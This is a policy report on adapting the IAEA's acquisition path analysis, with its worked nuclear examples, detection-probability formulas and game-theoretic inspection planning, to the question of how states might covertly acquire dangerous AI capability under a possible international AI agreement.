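# Acquisition path analysis for AI: applying the IAEA's method to routes toward dangerous AI capability

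## Nuclear safeguards and the idea of applying their method to AI

Acquisition path analysis is a planning method used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. An acquisition path is a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain something an agreement forbids, which for the IAEA is nuclear material fit for a weapon. The agency's analysts list every technically plausible path open to a state, assess the paths, and use the results to decide what inspectors should look for and where.

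Since 2023, some companies, researchers and political leaders have proposed international oversight of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), often with the IAEA as the model. An agreement limiting AI would raise the same planning problem. A state that wanted to break the agreement might secretly buy chips, steal a finished model or recruit people who know how to build one, and inspectors could not watch every route equally closely.

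### What the IAEA does and what states promise

The IAEA was founded in 1957. Its inspections, material accounting and information analysis are collectively called safeguards. The IAEA says their objective is to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting misuse early. A government has less reason to try to build nuclear weapons if it expects inspectors to catch it in time.

Most safeguards rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Article III, quoted in Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA. This is usually a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. The state must report the location, chemical composition and amount of its material,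 according to the US Department of Energy's *Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement (CSA) Basics*. It also reports transfers, supplies design information on its facilities and admits inspectors, sometimes without warning. Material and sites are called declared if the state has reported them and undeclared if it has not.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. The agency therefore concentrates on uranium and plutonium. Both metals are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. However, civilian nuclear power uses the same materials. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for fuel, by raising the share of the isotope that fissions easily, can enrich it further for a weapon, and reactors produce plutonium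 as a by-product.

Inspectors use a benchmark called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of building a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium. Baker notes that critics think a weapon could be built with several times less material.

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

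### Iraq and the turn to the state as a whole

For its first decades, the agency mostly checked what states showed it. Its first annual safeguards report, covering 1976, reported no diversion of a significant quantity of safeguarded material in any of the 40 states where the agency had inspected. Mayhew (2020), in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, notes that "safeguarded" here meant what the agency now calls declared. The yearly statement barely changed until the 1990s, and the one for 1990 again reported no problems.

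Iraq was among the states under inspection. According to Thome (1992), a former member of the team that later investigated the country, the agency's knowledge of Iraq's nuclear work came from visits, twice a year, to the declared research centre at Tuwaitha. After the Gulf War the UN Security Council ordered a full accounting, and on 15 April 1991 the IAEA set up an Action Team for the job. Twelve days later Iraq submitted a declaration limited to material it had already reported. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the declaration omitted plants that made uranium compounds at Al Jesira, sites for enriching uranium with electromagnets at Al Tarmiya and Al Sharqat, and weapons development facilities at Al Atheer and Al Qa Qaa. Iraq had also worked on gas centrifuges, on laser and chemical enrichment, and on separating plutonium in the laboratory. Mayhew cites an estimate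 that the programme could have produced a weapon by autumn 1993 if nobody had found it.

The inspectors at Tuwaitha had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, meaning accurate about the items in it. They had not established whether it was complete, meaning that it covered everything Iraq was required to declare. In 1992 the agency also found anomalies in North Korea's first declaration, and from then on it tried to verify that declarations were both correct and complete.

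Writers disagree about whether this was a new power. Baker describes comprehensive agreements as intended only for known facilities. Mayhew holds that the authority was always wider and that the narrow focus was a habit. The legal text favours Mayhew, since it covers "all" material in "all" peaceful activities, and the agency's Board of Governors confirmed that reading in February 1992. But the broad mandate had done little good, because the template agreement spelled out almost no procedure for finding what a state had left out. The one clear tool was the special inspection, which the agency had formally invoked three times before 1992, always at declared locations.

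Reform followed in stages and included the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The same effort also produced the State-level concept, the practice of planning safeguards for a state as a whole rather than facility by facility. Some member states objected to the concept in 2012, and Mayhew found it still in dispute eight years later.

Acquisition path analysis is the technical core of this planning. The IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach* describes the sequence as analysing the plausible paths, setting technical objectives for the steps along them, and then choosing measures that meet those objectives. The method is in use today. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool that supports it, and three of the paper's four authors work in the agency's safeguards department.

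Verifying completeness remains much harder than verifying correctness. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For 61 others that had accepted the Additional Protocol, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating possible undeclared activity. Baker writes that the agency relies heavily on tips from national intelligence services to learn of secret sites. Inspectors also need access to sites, and in June 2026 the agency was unable to inspect the Iranian facilities affected by the previous year's war, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

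### How developers make a frontier AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Making one takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations in parallel. Developers run them in data centres, which supply power, cooling and fast links between chips. "Compute" means either this hardware or the number of calculations it performs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts training compute at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a ten-thousandfold rise in two model generations.

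The second ingredient is training data, which consists of text, computer code, images and other material, much of it from the internet. In the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of this data. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve those predictions. This stage lasts weeks or months. The resulting numbers, called weights, hold what the model has learned. They can be copied as a file, and anyone with that file, suitable software and enough chips can run the model.

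Developers then train this raw predictor further to make it useful. They use examples of good answers, ratings of its output, and problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. They may also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The procedures for all these stages are called training methods. Some are public, and others are trade secrets known to a company's staff. Better training methods can reach the same capability with less compute.

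Deployment is the stage at which people or other programs use the model. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and offer access through a website or a programming interface, or it can use the model only in-house. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Running a model also takes compute. A developer can make a model more capable by giving it tools, such as a web browser, or more time to work on a problem.

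### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 three founders of OpenAI cited the IAEA as a model for governing AI more intelligent than people. Quartz reported that they wanted an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for safety and restrict deployment. Belfield lists the Pope and the UN Secretary-General among the others who raised the idea that year.

The idea of an IAEA for AI returned to prominence in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that the world may need "something like an IAEA" (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). In May the company backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, 2026). Altman published a fuller plan on 2 July. It used aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models alongside the IAEA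 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Other company heads favor domestic regulators. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Altman's plan with those of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants a US federal agency that can block a model's release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who prefers a standards body that industry funds and the government oversees. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), the academics Chesterman and Hall want a global agency to grow out of UN talks, so that neither a handful of companies nor a few powerful states settle the matter alone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's earlier plan for a UN-convened agency by 2028, starting with negotiations between the United States and China.

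Belfield gives the most detailed account of what such a body would copy from the IAEA. The IAEA develops safeguards standards, monitors and inspects, and promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology; an International AI Agency would do the same for frontier AI. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage finds that versions of the proposal differ, but that a key part is access to compute supply chains, so that inspectors know where the biggest data centres are and can visit them. Brundage also thinks such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI, and cites Iran as evidence.

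Belfield answers three objections to the analogy: that states do not agree on the danger as they did over nuclear weapons in 1957, that AI is intangible software, and that the IAEA has itself failed. To the first, Belfield replies that tests of actual models will supply evidence of the danger, and to the third, that most assessments judge the agency remarkably successful. The objection about software is the hardest to dismiss. Belfield grants that a trained model is intangible, but argues that training one takes vast amounts of equipment and energy, which inspectors can monitor, and that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies. This is a good answer for a state that trains its own model, but not for one that copies someone else's weights. Belfield also concedes that the case for IAEA-like institutions would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread across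 many sites, reduced the need for giant data centres. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy calls an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

How much these doubts matter depends on which routes are open to a given state and how easy each one is. Acquisition path analysis is the IAEA's method for assessing those routes. The proposals mostly borrow the agency's institutions and inspections rather than this planning method, which is the subject of this report.

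### What "dangerous capability" can mean

The analysis has to specify what a state might be trying to acquire. For the IAEA, this is an amount of nuclear material, measured in kilograms. For AI there are several candidates, and an agreement could forbid any one of them or a combination.

One dangerous capability is helping people without expert training do weapons work that once required it, especially on biological weapons. Another is cyberattack. Axios reports that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all cite dangers of both kinds. Baker gives the example of a rule that would require developers to stop training a large model once its offensive cyber skills reached a set level on an objective benchmark.

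An agreement might instead target automated AI research, the ability of AI systems to build better ones. Belfield expects government testers to track it. This ability raises a different kind of concern, because a state that had such a system could use it to reach the other capabilities faster. The last possible target is superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. Miotti (2026) calls for a ban on it in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

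The paths depend on which dangerous capability analysts choose to guard against. A small specialised model might be enough to help with one type of weapon, while superintelligence may require more compute than any state could easily hide.

### The nearest published work

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published acquisition path analysis of AI. The nearest work deals with verification, which means checking compliance once a rule exists. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), probably the closest, goes through the IAEA's tools one at a time. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) draws lessons from the IAEA and from arms control treaties.

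Baker's study reviews nuclear verification more broadly and concludes that, with substantial preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has already managed. An appendix comes close to a list of paths, covering efforts to get advanced chips to undeclared locations, to run them there, and to tamper with chips at known locations. But these are all ways of cheating on chip accounting, and an acquisition path analysis would also have to cover weights, data and people, and compare the routes.

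This report therefore constructs its own application of the full method to AI. Its account of the IAEA's practice comes from published sources, as do many of its facts about chips, models and theft. Any AI path or ranking without a named source is an extrapolation from the nuclear method.

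## How the IAEA lists a state's paths and sets inspection goals

For each state, a State evaluation group carries out the IAEA's acquisition path analysis. The group is a team of safeguards staff with the expertise to judge everything the agency knows about the country. *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues, 2014) lists the four steps in the agency's internal guide: the group gathers information on the state's past, present and planned nuclear capabilities, draws the technically plausible paths as a diagram, assesses each step along them and estimates how long each path would take. The group then writes a State-level safeguards approach, an internal document that sets out what inspectors should try to detect in that state and how.

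The IAEA does a full acquisition path analysis only for states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) counts eight states with narrower agreements. Five are nuclear-weapon states that have offered some facilities for inspection, and three have accepted safeguards only on specified items. For these eight, the agency uses diversion path analysis, which covers only the material and facilities under safeguards. At a research reactor, for example, analysts would consider whether the state could divert fresh fuel, fuel in the core or spent fuel, or secretly irradiate other material, but not whether it could build a second reactor elsewhere.

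### Gathering information and drawing the paths

Most of the information comes from the state's own reports and from inspections. Cooley and Moran's *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards* also lists other states' reports of imports and exports, and open sources that the agency has validated.

Analysts interpret this material using the physical model, the agency's catalogue of the nuclear fuel cycle. The IAEA compiled it with outside experts in the 1990s, during the reforms that followed the discoveries in Iraq. The catalogue describes each known way of carrying out a stage of the cycle, the equipment and materials it requires, and the signs it leaves. Enrichment, for example, has separate entries for gas centrifuges, electromagnetic separation, lasers and several other techniques.

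The IAEA calls these signs indicators and grades them by strength in the model. They include specially designed equipment, ordinary industrial goods with a nuclear use, research and training, and traces released into the environment. A strong indicator almost never appears without the process in question, while a weak one has many innocent explanations. A rotor built for a uranium centrifuge would be strong evidence of enrichment. High-strength aluminium would be weaker evidence, because aircraft makers buy it too.

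Analysts also build the diagram of paths from the processes in the catalogue. They compare these processes with what the state has and what it could plausibly build or obtain. A state can therefore have paths that include reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, even if it has no reprocessing plant.

The group does not judge whether a government intends to follow any of these paths, so the agency can plan inspections without accusing anyone or relying on a government's present intentions. A path is complete once the state has nuclear material suitable for a weapon. The analysis does not cover weaponization, the design and assembly of the explosive itself.

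### A path through a conversion plant and a research reactor

The IAEA illustrates the method with a state that has declared two facilities, a research reactor and a uranium conversion plant, which changes uranium from one chemical form to another. In the example path, the state diverts some uranium from the plant and secretly makes it into targets, which are pieces of material to be irradiated. It puts the targets into the declared reactor, where neutrons turn part of the uranium into plutonium. It then dissolves the targets at a secret site and chemically separates the plutonium.

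For each step, the IAEA sets a technical objective, which is to detect that step. Each technical objective serves one of three generic objectives, which are the same for every state with a comprehensive agreement.

| Step | Technical objective | Generic objective |
|---|---|---|
| Divert uranium from the declared conversion plant | Detect diversion of declared uranium | Detect diversion of declared material |
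| Make targets at an undeclared site | Detect undeclared target manufacture | Detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state |
| Irradiate the targets in the declared reactor | Detect misuse of the reactor | Detect undeclared production or processing at declared facilities |
| Reprocess the targets at an undeclared site | Detect undeclared reprocessing | Detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state |

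The path crosses between declared and undeclared sites three times. Inspectors who watched only the declared sites would have two chances to detect it, at the conversion plant and at the reactor.

The group then chooses safeguards measures for each objective. The IAEA illustrates this step with a different path, in which a state diverts spent fuel from a declared reactor, reprocesses it in a research reactor's hot cell (a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material) and secretly converts the plutonium to metal. For the diversion, the agency lists inspections and nuclear material accountancy, which compares the operator's records with measured stocks. For the misuse of the hot cell, it lists inspections and design information verification, in which inspectors check that a facility still matches the plans the state submitted. For the secret conversion, it lists the evaluation of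 open sources and, if the state has accepted the Additional Protocol, complementary access, which lets inspectors visit a wider range of places.

In the uranium example, inspectors would likewise check the conversion plant's stocks against its records and look for signs of unreported targets at the reactor. For the two secret steps, analysts would search trade data, scientific papers and satellite images, and inspectors could request access to suspicious sites. Where possible, the group identifies more than one measure for each objective so that it can compare their costs.

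### Estimating how long each path takes

How long a path would take strongly affects how much attention it gets. In 2014, Nakao and colleagues described difficulties with the analysis and suggested clearer assessment forms and software support. In 2019 the IAEA began a project to make the analysis more consistent across states. It finished the project in 2023 and completed the resulting internal procedure in 2024.

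The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how analysts now estimate the time a state would need to process material in an undeclared facility or misuse a declared one. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the agency define a model undeclared facility, with standard times for processing one significant quantity of material. The experts also specified the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run such a facility. For declared facilities, analysts base their estimates on the site's technical features.

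The agency sorts the finished paths into three classes: near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term (five years or more). Short paths and paths that involve more sensitive material get more frequent and more intensive verification.

Standard times help two teams with the same facts reach the same estimate, but that estimate can still be wrong, since forecasts of how fast a country could master a new nuclear technology are uncertain. For example, if a state has already built a secret pilot plant, its path could be years shorter than the IAEA estimated.

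### Quantities, deadlines and detection probabilities

Before the State-level concept, the agency planned inspections mainly from its Safeguards Criteria, a rulebook from the late 1980s that specifies how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of facility. The Criteria rely on significant quantities, timeliness goals for detecting an abrupt diversion, and required probabilities of detection.

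The table combines the significant quantities in the IAEA's safeguards glossary with the timeliness goals in the Criteria.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg | One month, or three months if irradiated |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | One month, or three months if irradiated |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three months if irradiated |
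| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium | One year |
| Thorium | 20 t | One year |

The figures for enriched uranium refer to the mass of the fissile isotope, uranium-235, not the total mass of uranium. Uranium enriched to 90% contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in about 28 kilograms of metal, while uranium enriched to 20% contains the same amount in 125 kilograms.

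Plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium are direct-use materials, meaning a state could make them into an explosive without further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. If they are still inside irradiated fuel, the state must first separate them, so inspectors have three months instead of one. The materials in the last two rows need enrichment or irradiation first, so their deadline is longer.

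The IAEA based the deadlines on the time needed to turn diverted material into weapon components, assuming that it could not rule out any state's technical ability to do this. However, the deadlines only loosely match the conversion times. The glossary lists a conversion time of seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, so a state could finish well within the one-month goal.

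The Criteria set detection probabilities at three levels: low (20%), medium (50%) and high (90%). The level depends on the material and the purpose of the inspection, and is higher for direct-use material.

These percentages determine how much work inspectors must do. Take an invented store of 100 identical containers, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium. A state would have to empty four of them to obtain a significant quantity. If inspectors choose containers at random and always recognise an empty one, a standard approximation gives the number they must check:

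n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of containers, d is the number the state must empty, and β is the non-detection probability, the chance that inspectors miss the diversion. Inspectors must check 6 containers for a 20% chance of detection (β = 0.8), 16 for a 50% chance, and 44 for a 90% chance. Moving from medium (50%) to high (90%) nearly triples the work, which is a good reason to reserve the high level for the most sensitive material.

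Uniform rules are clear, but they can spread inspection effort badly. In *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, Roberts objects that the timeliness goals involve hundreds of very low-risk facilities and that the agency lacks the resources to meet the goals everywhere. The IAEA also found that because the Criteria listed inspectors' activities but not the technical objectives behind them, staff concentrated on completing the list. The agency has nevertheless kept the Criteria. Its 2014 plans for states without the broader conclusion, the finding that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, made them the main basis for work at declared facilities.

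### Which objectives come first

Under the State-level concept, the agency ranks the technical objectives and uses the ranking to decide how often and how intensively to apply each measure. The IAEA names five considerations:

- for states with comprehensive agreements, the state's technical capability to obtain weapons-usable material by a particular path
- for states with narrower agreements, its capability to divert material or misuse a facility
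- the stage of the fuel cycle, with priority for material from which a state could readily make weapons
- the agency's ability to address the objective effectively
- the number of paths the objective covers

The first two considerations apply to different kinds of agreement, so analysts weigh four in total for any one state. Some research groups have turned such judgements into scoring formulas.

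In the uranium example, the considerations conflict. Detecting secret reprocessing should rank high on the last one, because every path that produces plutonium in a reactor requires the state to separate it from irradiated material. Reprocessing also comes late in the fuel cycle, close to usable material. But inspectors do not know where the reprocessing would take place, whereas they can visit the declared reactor. An objective that matters less in principle may therefore deserve more inspections, because they are more likely to succeed.

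### What the agency takes into account about a state

Two states with similar facilities can still receive different inspection plans. To keep these differences objective, the IAEA limits itself to six state-specific factors:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn about the state
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of the national or regional system that accounts for nuclear material
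- the agency's ability to use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring or unannounced inspections
- the nature and scope of the state's cooperation
- the agency's experience of carrying out safeguards in the state

The list is exhaustive and excludes political considerations, though governments have disputed whether the results are fair.

The second factor has the most direct effect on the paths. Cooley and Moran, of the Y-12 nuclear complex in the United States, give the example of a state able to build a centrifuge plant. The agency might give higher priority to detecting that state's production or import of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The third factor can save inspectors work, for instance through joint inspections with a competent regional authority. However, the agency cannot rely on a national authority's records alone, because it must assume that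 a government body would take part in any diversion the state ordered.

Cooley and Moran looked for ways to quantify the factors but concluded that the general characteristics behind them could not be meaningfully measured. They also argue that the factors should not be used to grade states. In their account, poor cooperation means that the agency may need more inspections to meet the same objectives, but it does not change the paths open to a state or the priority of the objectives.

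This separation is incomplete, because poor cooperation can affect priorities indirectly by delaying the broader conclusion. The first factor includes whether the state has received that conclusion. Cooley and Moran write that if it has, the agency might give a lower priority to detecting the diversion of spent fuel from a power reactor. They also report that some states have not received the conclusion because of deficiencies in cooperation.

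### From path goals to inspection schedules

The revised procedure links the ranking to the inspections by adding a path coverage goal, which is a detection goal for the path as a whole. According to the IAEA, the goal is higher for short paths that involve sensitive material, such as separated plutonium, or sensitive processes, such as enrichment.

Analysts then give each technical objective a performance target, which is the level of detection required at that step. They set these targets so that the steps together meet the goal for the path, considering where effective measures exist and how efficiently inspectors can use them. On the uranium path, they might set a high target for the declared reactor and a lower one for the hidden target workshop.

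Targets for declared steps can draw on sampling statistics like those for the plutonium store, but hidden steps offer nothing comparable to sample. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* suggests, based on IAEA presentations, that the agency will define targets for hidden steps by how often it conducts particular analyses at headquarters and, where possible, visits such as complementary access. The performance targets in the revised procedure fit that description, since they specify how often analysts must reassess a state's ability to develop enrichment, reactors and reprocessing. However, frequency measures effort, and an analysis repeated every year may still have little chance of finding a well-hidden plant. The coverage of a path made up mostly of secret steps is therefore hard to verify.

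Software now handles much of this procedure. The IAEA (2018) listed deriving inspection frequencies and intensities from performance targets among its 15 highest-priority capabilities. The improvement project then produced a tool to do this, called Pathfinder. As Vincze and colleagues describe it, a State evaluation group uses Pathfinder to do the path analysis, apply the agency's coverage goals in a standard way and assign performance targets to the steps. The program then calculates the minimum frequencies and intensities of safeguards measures that would meet those targets. Frequency means, for example, the number of inspections a year at a facility, and intensity means how much inspectors do on each visit.

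People still make the final choices. The group selects the measures and tries to reduce the number of visits, since one inspection can serve several technical objectives. Senior managers and a departmental committee review the result before the head of the safeguards department approves it.

So far the new procedure has redistributed inspections more than it has added to them. The IAEA reports that the expected number of field verification activities a year stayed the same or fell for almost all states, while a few needed a limited increase. This was partly because the agency had to keep the new approaches within its existing resources.

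The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2024) lists 135 states with comprehensive agreements and a State-level approach at the end of June 2024, up from 131 four years earlier (IAEA, 2020). Those 135 states held 97%, measured in significant quantities, of the safeguarded material in all states with comprehensive agreements. The agency wrote approaches for three more states over the following year, which would bring the total to 138 if none lapsed.

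Far fewer of these approaches follow the revised procedure. By June 2025 the agency had applied it to 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) still gives the number of states with that conclusion as 75. The agency began with the states it already had the most assurance about, and in 2025 it was still adapting the procedure for states where it had not yet ruled out undeclared activity.

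## How paths are scored and ranked

The IAEA's revised procedure gives priority to short paths and sensitive material, but its detailed rules are internal. Clemens Listner of the Jülich research centre in Germany and five colleagues have published a fully mathematical alternative. Their method turns experts' grades into a ranked list of paths and gives each path a minimum probability of detection. The fullest account is *Acquisition Path Analysis Quantified* (2015), in the *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management*. The German government sponsored the work under a joint programme with the IAEA, but the method is a research proposal, not the agency's official procedure.

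The scoring method was designed so that states would receive different inspection plans only for reasons that others could check and reproduce. It was also meant to help the IAEA justify how it divides its money between declared and secret sites, which is hard without detection probabilities for both. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, points out that inspectors can calculate their chance of detecting a diversion at a declared site but have avoided doing so for secret ones.

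### Drawing the network

The method represents a state's options as a graph. Each node is a form of nuclear material, such as natural uranium, reactor fuel, irradiated fuel or separated plutonium. Each edge is a process the state could use to obtain a material or turn it into another. Every path starts at a node labelled "Origin" and ends at material usable in a weapon.

There are four kinds of edge:

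- diversion, in which the state removes material from a declared facility
- misuse, in which it uses a declared facility for undeclared production
- undeclared import, in which it secretly obtains material from abroad
- clandestine processing, in which it works on material at a secret site

Two nodes can have more than one edge between them. A state with a declared enrichment plant could enrich diverted uranium there or at a secret plant, and these count as two paths. Analysts begin with a general graph based on the IAEA's physical model and delete the edges a particular state cannot use, such as misuse of an enrichment plant it doesn't have. They keep the clandestine edges for every state, because any state might build a secret plant. The nodes could also be AI chips or model weights, since nothing in this structure is specific to uranium.

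### From grades to a ranking

Experts grade each step from 0 to 3 on technical difficulty, time and cost, where 0 means very attractive to the state and 3 means very unattractive. The three criteria come from the Generation IV International Forum, which uses them to assess how well new reactor designs resist misuse. The experts grade each step as if there were no inspectors, because the risk of detection enters the calculation later.

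The weight of an edge, w, is the mean of its three grades:

w = (difficulty + time + cost) / 3

The length of a path, l, is the sum of the weights of its edges. Suppose experts grade a diversion 1, 0 and 1, and the misuse of an enrichment plant 2, 1 and 1. The weights are the averages of these grades, 0.67 and 1.33, so a path consisting of these two steps has a length of 2. This length is a score, and a lower score means a more attractive path. The IAEA's own procedure measures path length in years.

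A computer program then finds every path by depth-first search. It follows one route until it reaches weapons-usable material or a dead end, then goes back to the last junction and tries the next branch, until none are left. It sorts the paths by length but keeps the unattractive ones, because a state might choose one that inspectors had neglected.

### How much detection is enough

The next step is to estimate what each path is worth to the state. The method gives the most attractive path a value of 1 and scales the others against it:

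dᵢ = l₁ / lᵢ

Here dᵢ is the state's payoff from completing path i undetected, lᵢ is the length of that path, and l₁ is the length of the most attractive path. A path twice as long as the most attractive one has a payoff of 0.5. The state's payoff is 0 if it complies with the agreement and −b if it is caught.

The chance of getting caught depends on every step. If β is the non-detection probability of a single step, the non-detection probability of the whole path is the product over its steps:

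βᵢ = β(first step) × β(second step) × … × β(last step)

If a path has two steps and inspectors miss each one half the time, the state has a 25% chance of completing the path unnoticed. This is the product of the chances of missing each step, and if several technical objectives cover the same step, each contributes its own factor.

The state's expected payoff from path i, written Hᵢ, is the value of success times the chance of success, minus the cost of getting caught times the chance of that:

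Hᵢ = dᵢβᵢ − b(1 − βᵢ)

If Hᵢ is below zero, the state does better by complying. Rearranging the inequality gives the detection probability that inspectors must exceed, which is the performance target for the path:

target = dᵢ / (dᵢ + b)

This target applies to a whole path, so it corresponds to the IAEA's path coverage goal, not to the agency's performance targets for single steps.

The remaining unknown is b. An IAEA advisory group proposed numerical detection goals in 1977, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, and the agency has long treated a 90% detection probability as sufficient at the most sensitive facilities. Listner and his co-authors apply the 90% figure to the most attractive path. That path's payoff is 1, so 1/(1 + b) must equal 0.9, which makes b one-ninth.

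Taken literally, this means that a government considers getting caught only a ninth as bad as success is good. Such a government would be very hard to deter. If it feared exposure as much as it valued success, b would be 1 and the target for the best path would fall to 50%. The model assumes the 90% figure, so the formula provides no evidence that governments are deterred at that level. The formula only adds a rule for lowering the target on less attractive paths.

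For simplicity, the targets also ignore false alarms. If inspectors sometimes accuse a complying state, compliance is worth slightly less than 0, and inspectors need a somewhat higher detection probability to make compliance the better choice.

### Choosing inspections as a game

Targets specify what inspectors need to achieve on each path, but not which combination of measures to use. To choose a combination, the method uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions where each side's result depends on what the other does. The state can comply or take any path. The inspectorate can pursue any combination of technical objectives, each with an estimated cost and effect on detection. Even ten objectives allow 1,024 combinations.

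The program calculates the expected result of every pairing for both sides. From worst to best, the outcomes for the inspectorate are a missed violation, a detected violation, a false alarm, and compliance without an alarm. Analysts can choose any numbers that keep this order.

The program then searches for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Suppose a state has two equally good paths and inspectors can watch only one. If they always watch the same path, the state will take the other, so that arrangement is not an equilibrium. Inspectors do better by choosing at random, and the method can produce such randomised plans.

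The method measures effectiveness as 1 plus the inspectorate's expected payoff at the equilibrium, with a missed violation scored at −1. Effectiveness is 0% if the state breaks the agreement with no chance of detection, and 100% if the state complies and false alarms almost never happen. Analysts can find the cheapest plan that reaches a given level of effectiveness by repeating the calculation with different spending limits.

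### An imaginary state with 2,060 paths

The INMM article tests the method on an invented state with a complex civil nuclear industry. Experts supplied the grades, costs and detection probabilities. The program found 2,060 plausible paths, and the strategic analysis used 21 of them, selected from across the ranking. The table shows seven of those 21.

| Rank | Path | Steps | Length | Payoff | Target |
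|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import finished weapons-usable uranium | 1 | 2.33 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 5 | Divert low-enriched uranium, enrich it further at the declared plant | 2 | 3.0 | 0.78 | 88% |
| 8 | Divert irradiated fuel, reprocess it at a declared plant | 2 | 3.67 | 0.64 | 85% |
| 14 | Divert uranium ready for enrichment, enrich it at a secret plant | 2 | 4.33 | 0.54 | 83% |
| 125 | Divert raw uranium, then process, convert and enrich it at secret sites | 4 | 6.0 | 0.39 | 78% |
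| 538 | Divert raw uranium, then make fuel, irradiate it and reprocess it at declared plants | 8 | 9.0 | 0.26 | 70% |
| 1509 | As path 538, but with four of the steps at secret sites | 8 | 12.0 | 0.19 | 64% |

The formulas reproduce these figures. For path 5, the payoff is 2.33/3.0, or 0.78, and the target is 0.78/(0.78 + 0.11), or 88%. For path 1509, the payoff is 2.33/12.0, or 0.19, and the target is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.11), or 64% using unrounded inputs.

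The targets vary much less than the lengths. Path 1509 is more than five times as long as the best path, but inspectors would still need to detect it almost two times out of three. The target falls to 50% only when a path is nine times as long as the best one. This is because b is small, which means the state loses little if caught, so even a modest gain is tempting.

The target for a path also has to be spread over its steps. If detection is equally likely at each step, inspectors need about a 65% chance per step on path 5 and only 12% on path 1509, where they have eight opportunities. On the top path they have one opportunity, so they need the full 90% at a single step. This is the highest target in the case study, and it applies to a secret import, signs of which could be anywhere in the world. Nobody has a tested way of measuring detection for that step.

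The overall results depend heavily on the assumed chance of detecting clandestine activity, because 16 of the 21 selected paths include an undeclared import or a secret site. The other five run entirely through declared facilities. Listner and colleagues therefore ran the game with several values for this chance. They outline four ways to estimate the chance of detection at hidden steps and acknowledge problems with each.

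### Problems with the scoring

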